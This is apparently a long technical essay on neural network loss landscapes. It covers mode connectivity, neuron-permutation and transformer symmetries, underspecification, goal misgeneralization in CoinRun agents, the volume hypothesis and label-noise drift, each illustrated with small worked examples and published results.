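Theories of nearly linear training cannot explain this improvement. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, point out that these theories cannot explain how a network learns even a single ReLU neuron unless the network's width is exponential in the number of inputs. Safran and colleagues explain the benefit of extra neurons by splitting neurons, much as Fukumizu and Amari did. Since all output weights are 1, they replace a neuron with weights w by two neurons with weights αw and (1 − α)w. If a student no wider than its teacher is at a bad minimum, and the lengths of its weight vectors sum to at most k, then for at least one of its neurons, splitting it turns the minimum into a saddle for every α between 0 and 1.

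They ran gradient descent at least 500 times for each k from 6 to 100. Every bad minimum they found met the condition on lengths, and splitting any of its neurons produced a saddle. They did not prove that all bad minima meet the condition, and their theorem does not rule out new minima that exist only in the wider network.

Extra student neurons make training more successful, but they also make the surface near the global minima less regular. With equal widths, the loss is strongly convex around each global minimum. With even one extra neuron, Safran and colleagues prove that both convexity and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, the inequality behind the proofs for very wide networks, fail arbitrarily close to typical global minima. Suppose two student neurons share the direction of one teacher neuron, and we move them sideways by η in opposite directions. Their outputs still add up correctly,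 except on a thin slice of inputs. The loss is then of order η³, but the squared gradient is at most of order η⁴, so no fixed μ > 0 keeps the squared gradient at least μ times the loss as η shrinks.

In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli study the remaining bad minima. They derived equations for the overlaps between student and teacher neurons and solved them numerically from 10,000 random starts, with a teacher of 17 neurons. The final losses clustered at discrete levels, each corresponding to a number of reversed neurons. A reversed neuron is a student neuron that points away from a teacher neuron while the others compensate, as in the six-neuron minimum.

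| Student neurons | Zero loss | One reversed | Two reversed | Three reversed | Four reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 13.09% | 27.52% | 29.05% | 18.94% | 7.55% |
| 18 | 59.29% | 0% | 2.10% | 10.83% | 8.99% |
| 19 | 99.63% | 0% | 0.05% | 0.31% | 0% |

One extra neuron eliminates the minima with a single reversed neuron, but some with two or more survive. Huang and colleagues find that the survivors are new arrangements involving the extra neuron, not copies of the narrower student's minima with an idle neuron added, so the splitting argument does not detect them. When they added an idle neuron to one of those old minima and disturbed the weights slightly, training moved away from the minimum, whereas it returned when there was no extra neuron.

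The exact benefit of the second extra neuron is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. For ordinary gradient descent with 19 neurons, a separate comparison of training methods in the same paper gives a success rate of 77.50% instead of 99.63%. The rate in that comparison is 99.48% when the output weights are also trained. The paper also states that nearly all runs succeed with one extra neuron, but its own figures are 59% and 64%. In all these figures, success becomes more common as the student gets wider.

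Huang and colleagues show that the effect of SGD's noise vanishes if the step size shrinks as the number of inputs grows. SGD then follows the same path as gradient descent and ends in the same bad minima.

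## Low-loss paths measured between trained networks

The theorems on connected sublevel sets require a layer of more than N neurons, or solutions that pass a test such as dropout stability. Many trained networks meet neither condition, so researchers have trained pairs of networks from different random starting points and searched for a path between the two networks in each pair on which the loss stays low. The search usually succeeds if the path may bend, a finding known as mode connectivity.

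### Searching for a curved path

Two groups reported such paths between image networks in early 2018. Garipov and colleagues, in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018), used simple curves, such as two straight segments that meet at a bend. The two trained networks at the ends stay fixed, and only the bend moves. Each step of the search picks a random point on the curve, computes the gradient of the loss there, and shifts the bend to reduce the loss at that point.

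For the two-weight loss (1 − vw)², adding one bend to a path can greatly reduce the maximum loss along it. The points (2, ½) and (½, 2) both have zero loss, but halfway along the straight line between them the loss is 0.316. If the path bends at (1, 1), the loss never exceeds 0.016, and moving the bend to (0.96, 0.96) lowers the maximum to 0.007.

Draxler and colleagues, in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018), adapted the nudged elastic band method from chemistry. Chemists use it to find the easiest route by which atoms can move from one stable arrangement to another (*Efficient Nudged Elastic Band Method using Neural Network Bayesian Algorithm Execution*, 2025). The adapted method places a row of intermediate networks between two trained networks. Each intermediate network moves to lower its loss, but only in directions perpendicular to the path, so it doesn't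 slide towards either end. Imaginary springs between neighbours keep the row from bunching up.

Both groups found paths on which the loss hardly rose. The loss rises much more along straight lines, and in the test by Kuditipudi and colleagues, accuracy on the straight line fell to the level of random guessing. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that SGD may settle in a large region where the minima are connected, even if the sublevel sets as a whole are not. This would explain why low-loss paths exist even between networks too narrow for the theorems.

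These searches start with both ends of the path known, whereas gradient descent has only the slope at its current position. For example, *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) used the nudged elastic band to join a local minimum to a global one in a network of 136 weights. The loss along the path was nearly flat, with small bumps, until it dropped sharply close to the global minimum. The paper describes such terrain as extremely difficult for gradient descent. The valley was also so narrow and curved that points between neighbouring networks in the row had a much higher loss, so a low loss at every network in the row doesn't guarantee a low loss along the whole path.

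*Loss Patterns of Neural Networks* (2019) describes the 2018 results as showing that any two local minima can be connected. That goes beyond the evidence, because the experiments tested only a sample of trained networks. If part of the low-loss set were disconnected from the rest and training almost never ended there, such a sample would not reveal it. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) reports multi-dimensional low-loss regions that join many separately trained networks at once, but these networks also all came from ordinary training.

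### The loss barrier on a straight line

A straight line requires no search, so it gives a simple measure of how far apart two networks are. The loss barrier between networks A and B is

B(θ_A, θ_B) = max { L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − [λL(θ_A) + (1 − λ)L(θ_B)] }

where the maximum is over all λ from 0 to 1. It is the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds the weighted average of the losses at the ends. If it is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected.

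In 2020, Jonathan Frankle and co-authors used straight lines between networks to study how much the order of the training data matters. They trained a network for a while, made two copies, and finished training each copy on the same data in a different random order. Varying when the copies separate shows how much shared training they need for the loss barrier between them to disappear. According to the summary in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), copies that separate early in training can already have a low-loss line between them.

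The two-weight surface suggests why the timing matters. If small random disturbances affect training, two copies of the network that separate near the saddle at the origin can end on different branches of the hyperbola, and every path between the branches reaches a loss of at least 1. If the copies separate at (0.5, 0.5) instead, both end near (1, 1) with only a tiny barrier between them. In larger networks too, chance events early in training may determine the region where training ends, while later ones only move the network within that region.

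### Reordering the neurons

Networks trained separately from the start usually have a high loss barrier on the straight line between them, even if they compute similar functions. One reason is that their neurons are in different orders. For example, the earlier ReLU network that has to output 1 for both of the inputs 1 and −1 has two neurons, with input weights 1 and −1 and output weights of 1. Halfway along the line between this network and a copy with its neurons swapped, both input weights are zero, so the network outputs 0 for both inputs and the summed squared error is 2. Undoing the swap removes the barrier because the two networks are then identical.

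Entezari and co-authors conjectured in 2021 that most barriers arise in this way. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) states the conjecture as the claim that if two trained networks are wide enough, then with high probability some reordering of one network's neurons makes the barrier between them small.

Testing this requires finding the right order, and a layer of 512 neurons has more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ orders. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) pairs neurons that have similar weights. The best pairing in one layer depends on the order of the neurons in adjacent layers, so the method goes through the layers repeatedly. On CIFAR-10, it found no low-loss line between networks of ordinary width, but the barrier fell to zero as the networks became wider. According to Ito and colleagues, the image network ResNet-20 needed 32 times its usual width,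 and VGG-16 needed four times. *Git Re-Basin* leaves open whether the method misses suitable orders in narrow networks or whether those networks differ in some other way.

The barrier also depends on how a network normalizes its neurons' responses, or rescales them to a standard size. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) note in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that the ResNets with zero barrier used layer normalization, which computes the scale afresh for each input. ResNets normally use batch normalization, which relies on averages stored during training. These averages no longer fit once the weights of two networks are mixed, and this mismatch can account for part of the measured barrier. In 2022, Jordan and co-authors extended the result to batch normalization by recomputing the averages for the mixed network.

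Very wide networks may not need their neurons reordered before averaging. Ito and colleagues trained networks 16 or 32 times their usual width on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing images, then averaged the weights of separately trained pairs without reordering. The averaged networks were only 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals. Reordering the neurons by weight matching improved the result only on MNIST.

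Their explanation is that each network uses only a few of the many directions available in its layers, and that two separately trained networks use different ones. Take two linear layers, with matrices W and V. The averaged network computes

¼(V_A + V_B)(W_A + W_B)x

If V_A maps W_B's outputs to nearly zero, and V_B does the same to W_A's, only approximately ¼(V_A W_A x + V_B W_B x) remains, which is half the average of the two networks' outputs. Each further layer halves it again. Ito and colleagues find a similar pattern in ReLU networks.

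Shrinking all the outputs of a classifier doesn't change which class has the highest score, but it makes the predictions less confident, which raises the cross-entropy. Ito and colleagues therefore multiply the outputs by a constant, chosen on a fifth of the test data, before they measure the loss. The barriers at the midpoint are then between 0.013 and 0.087. Without this correction, the loss rises, so the line leaves the low-loss region even though the networks on it classify well. The effect disappears when weight decay is too weak.

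### Symmetries of transformers

Current language models and many image models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it. Attention heads carry information between tokens, and feed-forward layers process each token separately.

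Reordering the attention heads or the feed-forward neurons doesn't change a transformer's function, but transformers have other symmetries. An attention head computes how much one token influences another using two matrices, W_Q and W_K, which affect the result only through their product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix M and W_K by the transposed inverse of M leaves this product unchanged. The residual stream can also be rotated without changing the function, if the layers undo the rotation when they read from the stream and apply it when they write to it. This works because normalization divides the numbers in the stream by their overall size, which a rotation leaves unchanged.

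Reordering cannot undo most of these changes. Suppose network B is a copy of network A with the sign of every number in the residual stream flipped. All weights that read from or write to the stream then have opposite signs in the two networks, so averaging the networks sets these weights to zero. Flipping the signs in B back before averaging prevents this, but no reordering does.

Theus and colleagues first align two transformers by comparing their weights, then train the alignment by gradient descent to lower the loss near the middle of the straight line between them. For pairs of six-layer image transformers with about 3 million parameters each, the barrier on CIFAR-10 was 1.69 without alignment, 0.45 when the alignment could only reorder the residual stream, and 0.00 when it could also rotate it. For two small GPT-2-type language models with about 45 million parameters each, the corresponding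 barriers were 4.35, 1.58 and 0.41. Training the alignment left the order of the heads and neurons almost unchanged, and most of the improvement came from small corrections to the rotation.

### Separate pretraining runs of language models

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) extended these measurements to published models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models in each pair had the same architecture but came from separate pretraining runs, the long first stage of training on general text. In the Pythia pairs, one model was trained on a text collection called the Pile and the other on a deduplicated version of it. Li and Shen transformed both models in each pair, training the transformations to lower the loss at random points on the line between them.

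| Models | Training text | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | The Pile, with and without duplicates | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | Same | 4.99 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | Same | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Same | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Hugging Face 1.8B | Educational web pages or the Pile | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo-7B | Two separate runs | 8.10 | 1.53 |

These numbers are easier to interpret as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Both Pythia-6.9B models have a perplexity of about 13, so their uncertainty about the next token is roughly that of a choice among 13 equally likely tokens. At the midpoint between them, perplexity is 558 without alignment and 15.7 with it. The two OLMo models have a perplexity of about 11, but at their midpoint it is still 52 after alignment. The OLMo models are about the same size as Pythia-6.9B, and Li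 and Shen suggest that training data, initialization and the course of optimization also affect the barrier.

None of these models is nearly as wide as the theorems require. Pythia-6.9B, for example, has 16,384 neurons in its widest layer and was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

The low barriers may partly reflect the choice of test text. Li and Shen trained the alignment on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barrier on held-out articles from it. A tenth of the way along the line between the Pythia-6.9B models, perplexity drops to 9.7, well below its value at either end. The transformations cannot change how the two original models behave, but they change every network in between, so training the transformations may have adapted those networks to Wikipedia text. The loss of ability is greater on other tests. On a set of science questions, the Pythia-1B model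 answers 83.9% correctly, but the aligned mixture of the two models answers 64.4%. On a test of physical common sense, where guessing gives 50%, the score falls from 71.0% to 56.4%.

The measured barriers may be higher than necessary. Li and Shen prove that transforming both models is equivalent to transforming only one, so both methods search the same set of straight lines. Yet transforming both lowered the barrier for Pythia-160M from 0.27 to 0.18, because the search worked better. The remaining barriers, including the one for OLMo-7B, could also be due to an imperfect search.

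Alignment also changes the path's endpoint from model B to a transformed copy of B, which lies elsewhere on the loss surface. A rotation can happen gradually without changing the function, but swapping two neurons at constant loss generally requires an idle neuron. A low barrier between model A and the copy therefore doesn't prove that a low-loss path connects A to B itself. This matters less for which goals training can reach, because the copy behaves exactly like B on every input.

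### Copies fine-tuned from one model

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model, usually on a smaller and more specialized dataset. Separately fine-tuned copies of one model share all of their pretraining, so the experiment by Frankle and co-authors suggests that the barriers between them should be low. Ito and colleagues say that averaging the weights of such copies works well, and Li and Shen consider merging them much easier than merging separately pretrained models. Both groups are commenting on earlier work and give no barrier measurements with these remarks.

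*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) tests an intermediate case. It replaces the feed-forward part of the first layer, the last layer or every layer in pretrained transformers with a mixture of experts, a group of 2 to 16 smaller networks that share the work. For each configuration, it fine-tunes three versions with different initializations, then aligns them. Low-loss lines appeared in every configuration, but each had only three pairs to test.

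### A bend in the path and a change of optimizer

Even after alignment, a straight line between two models can miss a low-loss region that curves. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type language models with about 30 million parameters on five text collections. When the models were aligned with the method of Theus and colleagues, the straight lines between them had barriers of 0.18 to 0.45. Adding one trainable bend to the path, as in the 2018 experiments, reduced the barriers to between 0.01 and 0.06.

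Zhang and colleagues also compared two optimizers, which are rules for turning gradients into weight updates. AdamW is the standard choice for language models, and Muon is a newer method whose updates act more evenly in all directions of a weight matrix. The resulting weights differ visibly in their stable rank, roughly the number of directions in which a matrix acts strongly. In one layer of a model with about 50 million parameters, the stable rank was 61 after training with AdamW and 140 after training with Muon. A bent path joined the two models, and at the points shown along it the loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55 while the stable rank rose steadily from 61 to 140. Zhang and colleagues note that neither optimizer typically produces models like those in the middle of the path. A path between two trained models can therefore contain low-loss settings that neither training method tends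 to reach.

In narrow networks, there may be no low-loss path between the two optimizers' solutions. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a network of two ReLU neurons without biases, where the inputs come in opposite pairs, x and −x, and all targets are non-zero. A neuron can be active on only one input of each pair, so fitting a pair takes both neurons, one for each input. As in the example with inputs 1 and −1, a neuron can switch from one input of a pair to the other only by passing through a point where the network fits at most one of them.

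Each way of dividing the pairs therefore gives a separate piece of the zero-loss set. With weight decay, AdamW can converge only to solutions in which no single weight is too large, while Muon can converge only to solutions in which no weight matrix stretches its input too much. Zhang and colleagues choose the data and the strength of weight decay so that these two kinds of solution lie in different pieces, even if we ignore the order of the neurons. Every path between them reaches a loss of at least ½, so once training with one optimizer has brought the loss below ½, no descent path leads to the other optimizer's solutions.

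## Equal training loss, different behaviour on new inputs

When a low-loss path joins two networks, all the networks along it fit the training data about equally well, but their outputs on other inputs can differ greatly. If a layer is wide enough, one connected zero-loss region contains a network for every possible set of outputs on a chosen list of new inputs.

### Choosing the outputs on new inputs

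Take N training inputs and M new ones, all different. Let H be the matrix of the last hidden layer's responses to the training inputs, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let G be the same matrix for the new inputs. With output weights v, the network outputs Hv on the training inputs and Gv on the new ones. Suppose the N + M rows of H and G are linearly independent, which requires at least N + M neurons. Then for any training targets y and any new outputs z, some v solves both equations:

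Hv = y and Gv = z

In effect, we have turned the new inputs into extra training examples and made up their labels.

Now keep the hidden layer fixed and take two solutions, v with new outputs z and v′ with new outputs z′. On the straight line between them, the outputs on the training inputs are

H(λv + (1 − λ)v′) = λy + (1 − λ)y = y

The training loss therefore stays at zero while the outputs on the new inputs move in a straight line from z′ to z. A classifier with ten classes can label 100 new images in 10¹⁰⁰ ways, and a single connected low-loss region contains networks that produce each of these labellings.

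Adding one neuron to the earlier network, with training inputs 1 and 2 and targets 1 and 0, is enough to show this. All three leaky-ReLU neurons have input weight 1. The original two have biases 0 and −1.5, and the third has bias −2. The new input is 3.

| Input | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.05 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 (new) | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |

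The output weights (1, −4, 2) fit both targets and give −1 for the new input, which continues the straight line through the training examples. The output weights (4/3, −16/3, 6) also fit both targets but give 2. Adding t · (1, −4, 12) to the output weights leaves the outputs for inputs 1 and 2 unchanged and raises the output for input 3 by 9t, so the output for 3 can be any number.

If the network has one hidden layer of at least N + M leaky-ReLU neurons, a descent path leads from any starting point to any choice of outputs on the new inputs. We can build this path by applying Nguyen's construction to all N + M inputs, with y and z as the targets. The training loss never rises along the path because it depends only on the outputs for the training inputs, which stay constant at first and then move in a straight line to y.

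Gradient descent reaches only one of these solutions from a given start. If we train only the output weights in the example and start them at zero, gradient descent ends at the solution nearest to zero, which gives −3.29 for the new input. If we start them at (0, 0, 6), it ends at a solution that gives 0.73.

### Starting from random labels

The starting point can also determine how well a real image network performs on new inputs after training. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) made several copies of each training image, blanked out some pixels in each, and gave each copy a random label. They trained a network until it had memorized these labels, then continued training it on the original images with the correct labels.

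With plain SGD, a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached 100% accuracy on the training set but only 56.0% on the test set. From an ordinary random start, the same network also reached 100% on the training set, but 84.8% on the test set. The distance between the starting and final weights was only 0.21 times the length of the final weight vector after the bad start, compared with 0.95 times after the random start. Liu and colleagues suggest that SGD changed the bad network just enough to fit the correct labels.

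Standard additions to SGD removed most or all of the damage. These included data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped and flipped images, and momentum, which adds part of the previous updates to each new one.

| Training on the correct labels | Test accuracy, random start | Test accuracy, bad start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
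| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Liu and colleagues argue that weight decay and augmentation change the loss surface far from its minima, which makes simple solutions easier to find. Augmentation also turns some new inputs into training inputs, so training leaves fewer outputs unconstrained. But momentum nearly closed the gap by itself without changing the loss, so the changed surface cannot be the whole explanation.

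### Copies that agree on familiar examples

Differences that appear only on unusual inputs are harder to notice than failures on the ordinary test set. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early transformer language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The training examples came from MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top.

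On held-out MNLI pairs, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two copies agreed on 93.1% of pairs on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This often works on ordinary text, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing gives 50%.

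*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This condition is stricter than equal training loss because it excludes networks that have merely memorized their examples.

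One of their illustrations is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate and the average length of an infection. Early case numbers determine only the epidemic's initial growth rate, which is the transmission rate minus the reciprocal of the average infection length. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with infections lasting ten days gives the same early growth as a rate of 0.7 with infections lasting two days. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first epidemic and under 5% in the second.

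They also analyse a network whose hidden layer is random and fixed, so training changes only the output weights. In the limit of many neurons and examples, two such networks with different random hidden layers have the same error on ordinary inputs, but their predictions differ almost as much as that error allows. A small shift in the inputs, designed to increase one network's error, can triple that error while barely affecting the other network's.

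Large networks trained in the usual way show similar differences. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

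In their language experiment, they also varied the pretraining seed, pretraining five BERT models and fine-tuning each one 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. They then tested whether the ratings linked professions to a gender. For example, a model might rate "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". The correlation between these ratings and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although performance on the similarity task varied only from 0.87 to 0.90.

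D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the training data favour the wrong answer. If doctors have marked suspicious skin lesions with ink, a classifier needs to use the ink to get the best score on similar photographs, so every well-trained copy will probably have the same defect. In underspecified cases, a network without the defect could score just as well, but training does not reliably produce one.

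### Straight lines and different shortcuts

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) measured the loss on held-out MNLI pairs along straight lines between the BERT copies trained by McCoy and colleagues, in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. The loss stayed low along lines between copies that did well on HANS, and along lines between copies that did badly. Lines from one group to the other usually crossed a barrier, even though all the copies share their pretraining.

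They then grouped the copies by the largest barrier on any part of the line between them, without using the HANS results. This produced two clusters. Networks in the larger one tended to rely on grammatical structure, while those in the smaller one treated sentences more like unordered collections of words. Models fine-tuned to recognize paraphrases or judge grammar also formed clusters that matched how they generalized.

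*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) calls sorting the copies by HANS accuracy "essentially equivalent" to sorting them by connectivity. The original result is less clear-cut, because Juneja and colleagues found that behaviour changes gradually near the boundary between the clusters and that the clusters also differ in their performance on ordinary MNLI pairs.

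Longer training of the paraphrase models did not bring the clusters together. Some networks near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster became more firmly separated from the other. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the clusters lie in distinct local minima that can trap training. Their measurements show that training stayed in a cluster, but a barrier on the straight line between two networks does not rule out a curved descent path out of the cluster.

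Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, tested both kinds of path between networks that used different cues. They added a small box to each CIFAR-10 image, at a position that depended on the class. Networks trained with the boxes learned to use the box's position, while networks trained on the original images relied on the pictured object. To confirm this, Lubana and colleagues moved the boxes to random positions, which greatly reduced the accuracy of the networks trained with boxes but not of the others.

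Networks that used different cues could be joined at low loss by a simple curve with one trainable middle point, but the straight line between them crossed a barrier, even after reordering the neurons. Networks that used the same cues could be joined by either kind of path. Lubana and colleagues also use Nguyen's 2019 theorem to show that a low-loss path exists between networks with different cues if the networks are sufficiently overparameterized.

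Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight low-loss line joins two networks, even after allowing for symmetries such as the order of neurons, the networks must use different cues. They prove this for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data. Networks that use different cues can still be joined by such a line. In the three-neuron example, the training loss is zero on the whole line from the network that outputs −1 for the new input to the one that outputs 2. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this exception for linear systems, and suggest that such lines can join networks with different cues only if the cues are similarly complex.

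Ordinary fine-tuning often failed to change which cue a network used. In one experiment, Lubana and colleagues trained a network on images, 60% of which had boxes, and then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without any. Its accuracy was 75.7% on images without boxes but fell to 23.6% when a box indicated the wrong class, so the network still relied on the boxes. Adding two terms to the fine-tuning loss worked better. One rewards a barrier on the straight line back to the original network, and the other rewards similar internal responses to images with and without boxes. With these terms, accuracy was 74.1% without boxes and 73.4% with misleading ones.

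### An agent that learned to go right

The theorems do not apply directly to reinforcement learning, because the system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, not from a fixed list of N labelled examples. But the rewards can leave behaviour in new situations just as undetermined. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The coin gives the only reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level.

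The trained agents reliably reached the coin. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles and went to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. Going right and going to the coin had earned exactly the same reward throughout training, so the reward alone could not determine which goal the agents learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result.

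An agent that ignores the coin still touches it by accident in many levels, so raw success rates can mislead. In another replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that this small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava.

A small change to the training levels changed the goal that agents learned. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of levels made agents much more likely to pursue the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins in any position.

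The original agents may not have had the features needed to pursue the coin. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin. If two scenes that differ only in the coin's position produce the same responses in the last hidden layer, no choice of output weights can make the agent act differently in them. The N + M argument requires independent responses, so the earlier layers would have to change before it could apply.

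Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across random seeds. Unlike the BERT copies, these agents repeatedly learned the same wrong goal, even though another goal would have earned the same reward.

### The share of parameter space each function fills

The N + M argument shows only that certain functions exist among the solutions. Some functions may correspond to far more parameter settings than others, and a random search would find those more often. According to the volume hypothesis, trained networks do well on new data mainly because parameter settings that generalize well fill most of the low-loss region, so almost any method of reducing the loss is likely to find one.

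A classifier with two parameters shows how such shares arise. Suppose it labels a number x as positive when wx + b > 0, and we draw w and b independently from the same Gaussian distribution centred on zero. About 7.4% of the draws fit the training data, in which 1 is positive and 3 is negative. Of these draws, 69% label the new input 2 as negative and 31% label it as positive, because the parameters that fit the data and give the negative label occupy a larger region of parameter space.

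Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared such shares with the results of training. For a function f that fits the training set S, the share is

P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(f) is the probability that random parameters produce f, and P(S) is the probability that they produce any function that fits. The comparison was with the probability that SGD, from a random start, ends at f. To estimate that probability, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment and counted how often each pattern of labels on the test set occurred. The tasks had two classes and included handwritten digits, clothing images and film reviews.

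The two probabilities were strongly correlated across several kinds of network and variants of SGD. The shares varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the functions with large shares were simple and had low test error. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the way parameters map to functions is the main source of good generalization, while the optimizer, batch size and learning rate have smaller effects. They calculated the shares with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. They also usually stopped training once the network classified every training example correctly, so their comparison mostly leaves out the drift that SGD's noise can cause afterwards.

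In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on 11 examples with a loss designed to make them fail on five test examples. This produced bad solutions, but normal SGD training did not reach them. They also trained networks without gradients, for example by guess-and-check, which draws random parameters until a network classifies all the training examples correctly. They report that these networks generalized too, so good generalization does not depend strongly on the optimizer.

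Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, explain why a function with a larger share should need fewer training examples. If the right function's share is p, meaning that a random guess produces it with probability p, guess-and-check needs at most about 1/p guesses on average. It therefore chooses among about 1/p candidates, and the number of examples needed to rule out the wrong ones grows with log(1/p). A function with a share of one in a million would need only about twice as many examples as one with a share of one in a thousand.

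Later tests gave conflicting results. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) says experiments on small variants of MNIST have confirmed the prediction about guess-and-check. But as Pakman and colleagues recount, Peleg and Hein found in 2024 that networks found by guess-and-check generalized worse than those trained with SGD, and attributed the earlier success to how Chiang and colleagues had set up the initialization and loss. Peleg and Hein could use at most 32 training examples, because guess-and-check quickly becomes too slow as examples are added. Yang and co-authors used larger datasets and a sampling method from physics, and their results mostly supported the hypothesis.

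Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They studied networks with 76,000 to 152,000 parameters, each restricted to +1 or −1, on 30, 300 or 600 images. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm to estimate how many parameter settings have a given training and test accuracy. The algorithm takes a random walk through the settings and is less likely to enter combinations of accuracies it has visited often, so it also explores rare ones. They found that SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. Even the largest training set was only a hundredth the size of MNIST's.

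The hypothesis may hold less well for wider networks. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky, 2025) proves that in matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network, guess-and-check generalizes worse as layers get wider and better as layers are added. The connectivity theorems require very wide layers, so evidence from narrow networks may not apply to the networks those theorems cover.

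The volume hypothesis is also compatible with the bad solutions that Liu and colleagues found. Mingard and colleagues averaged their probabilities over random starting points, and a network that has memorized random labels is not a typical one. But fine-tuning doesn't start from random parameters either. The BERT copies all started from the same pretrained weights, and small differences in fine-tuning led them to generalize in several different ways.

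Even where a function's share of parameter space does determine whether training finds it, the function with the largest share may not be the one the designers wanted. Pakman and colleagues point out that whether a function generalizes well depends on the inputs used to test it. Tests of the volume hypothesis mostly used examples similar to the training data. On such examples in CoinRun, an agent that goes right would behave the same as one that goes to the coin. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that rely on simpler features, or on features that the network's structure favours. If going right fills more of parameter space than going to the coin, the volume hypothesis would predict the CoinRun agents' mistake.

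## Drift along the set of zero-loss solutions

Gradient descent stops once a network fits its training data exactly, because the gradient is then zero. SGD can keep moving if some noise remains after the errors are gone. The network then drifts along the zero-loss set, and its behaviour on new inputs can change while its fit stays the same. Theorists understand this drift best for label noise, a fresh random amount added to the target at every step. Practitioners sometimes add label noise because it can improve accuracy on new data.

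### An exact rule for two weights

Take the two-weight network with target y and loss ½(vw − y)². At each step, label noise replaces y with y + σ or y − σ, with equal probability. If r is the current error, meaning vw minus the noisy target, then SGD with step size η makes the updates

v ← v − ηrw and w ← w − ηrv

When we square both new weights and subtract, the terms containing 2ηrvw cancel, which leaves

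v² − w² ← (1 − η²r²)(v² − w²)

This rule is exact. In gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, the sum of the η²r² terms over any fixed training time goes to zero, so v² − w² stays constant. Ordinary gradient descent shrinks v² − w² slightly before r reaches zero. With label noise, r stays near σ or −σ even after the network has fitted the data, so v² − w² falls to about 37% of its value every 1/(η²σ²) steps.

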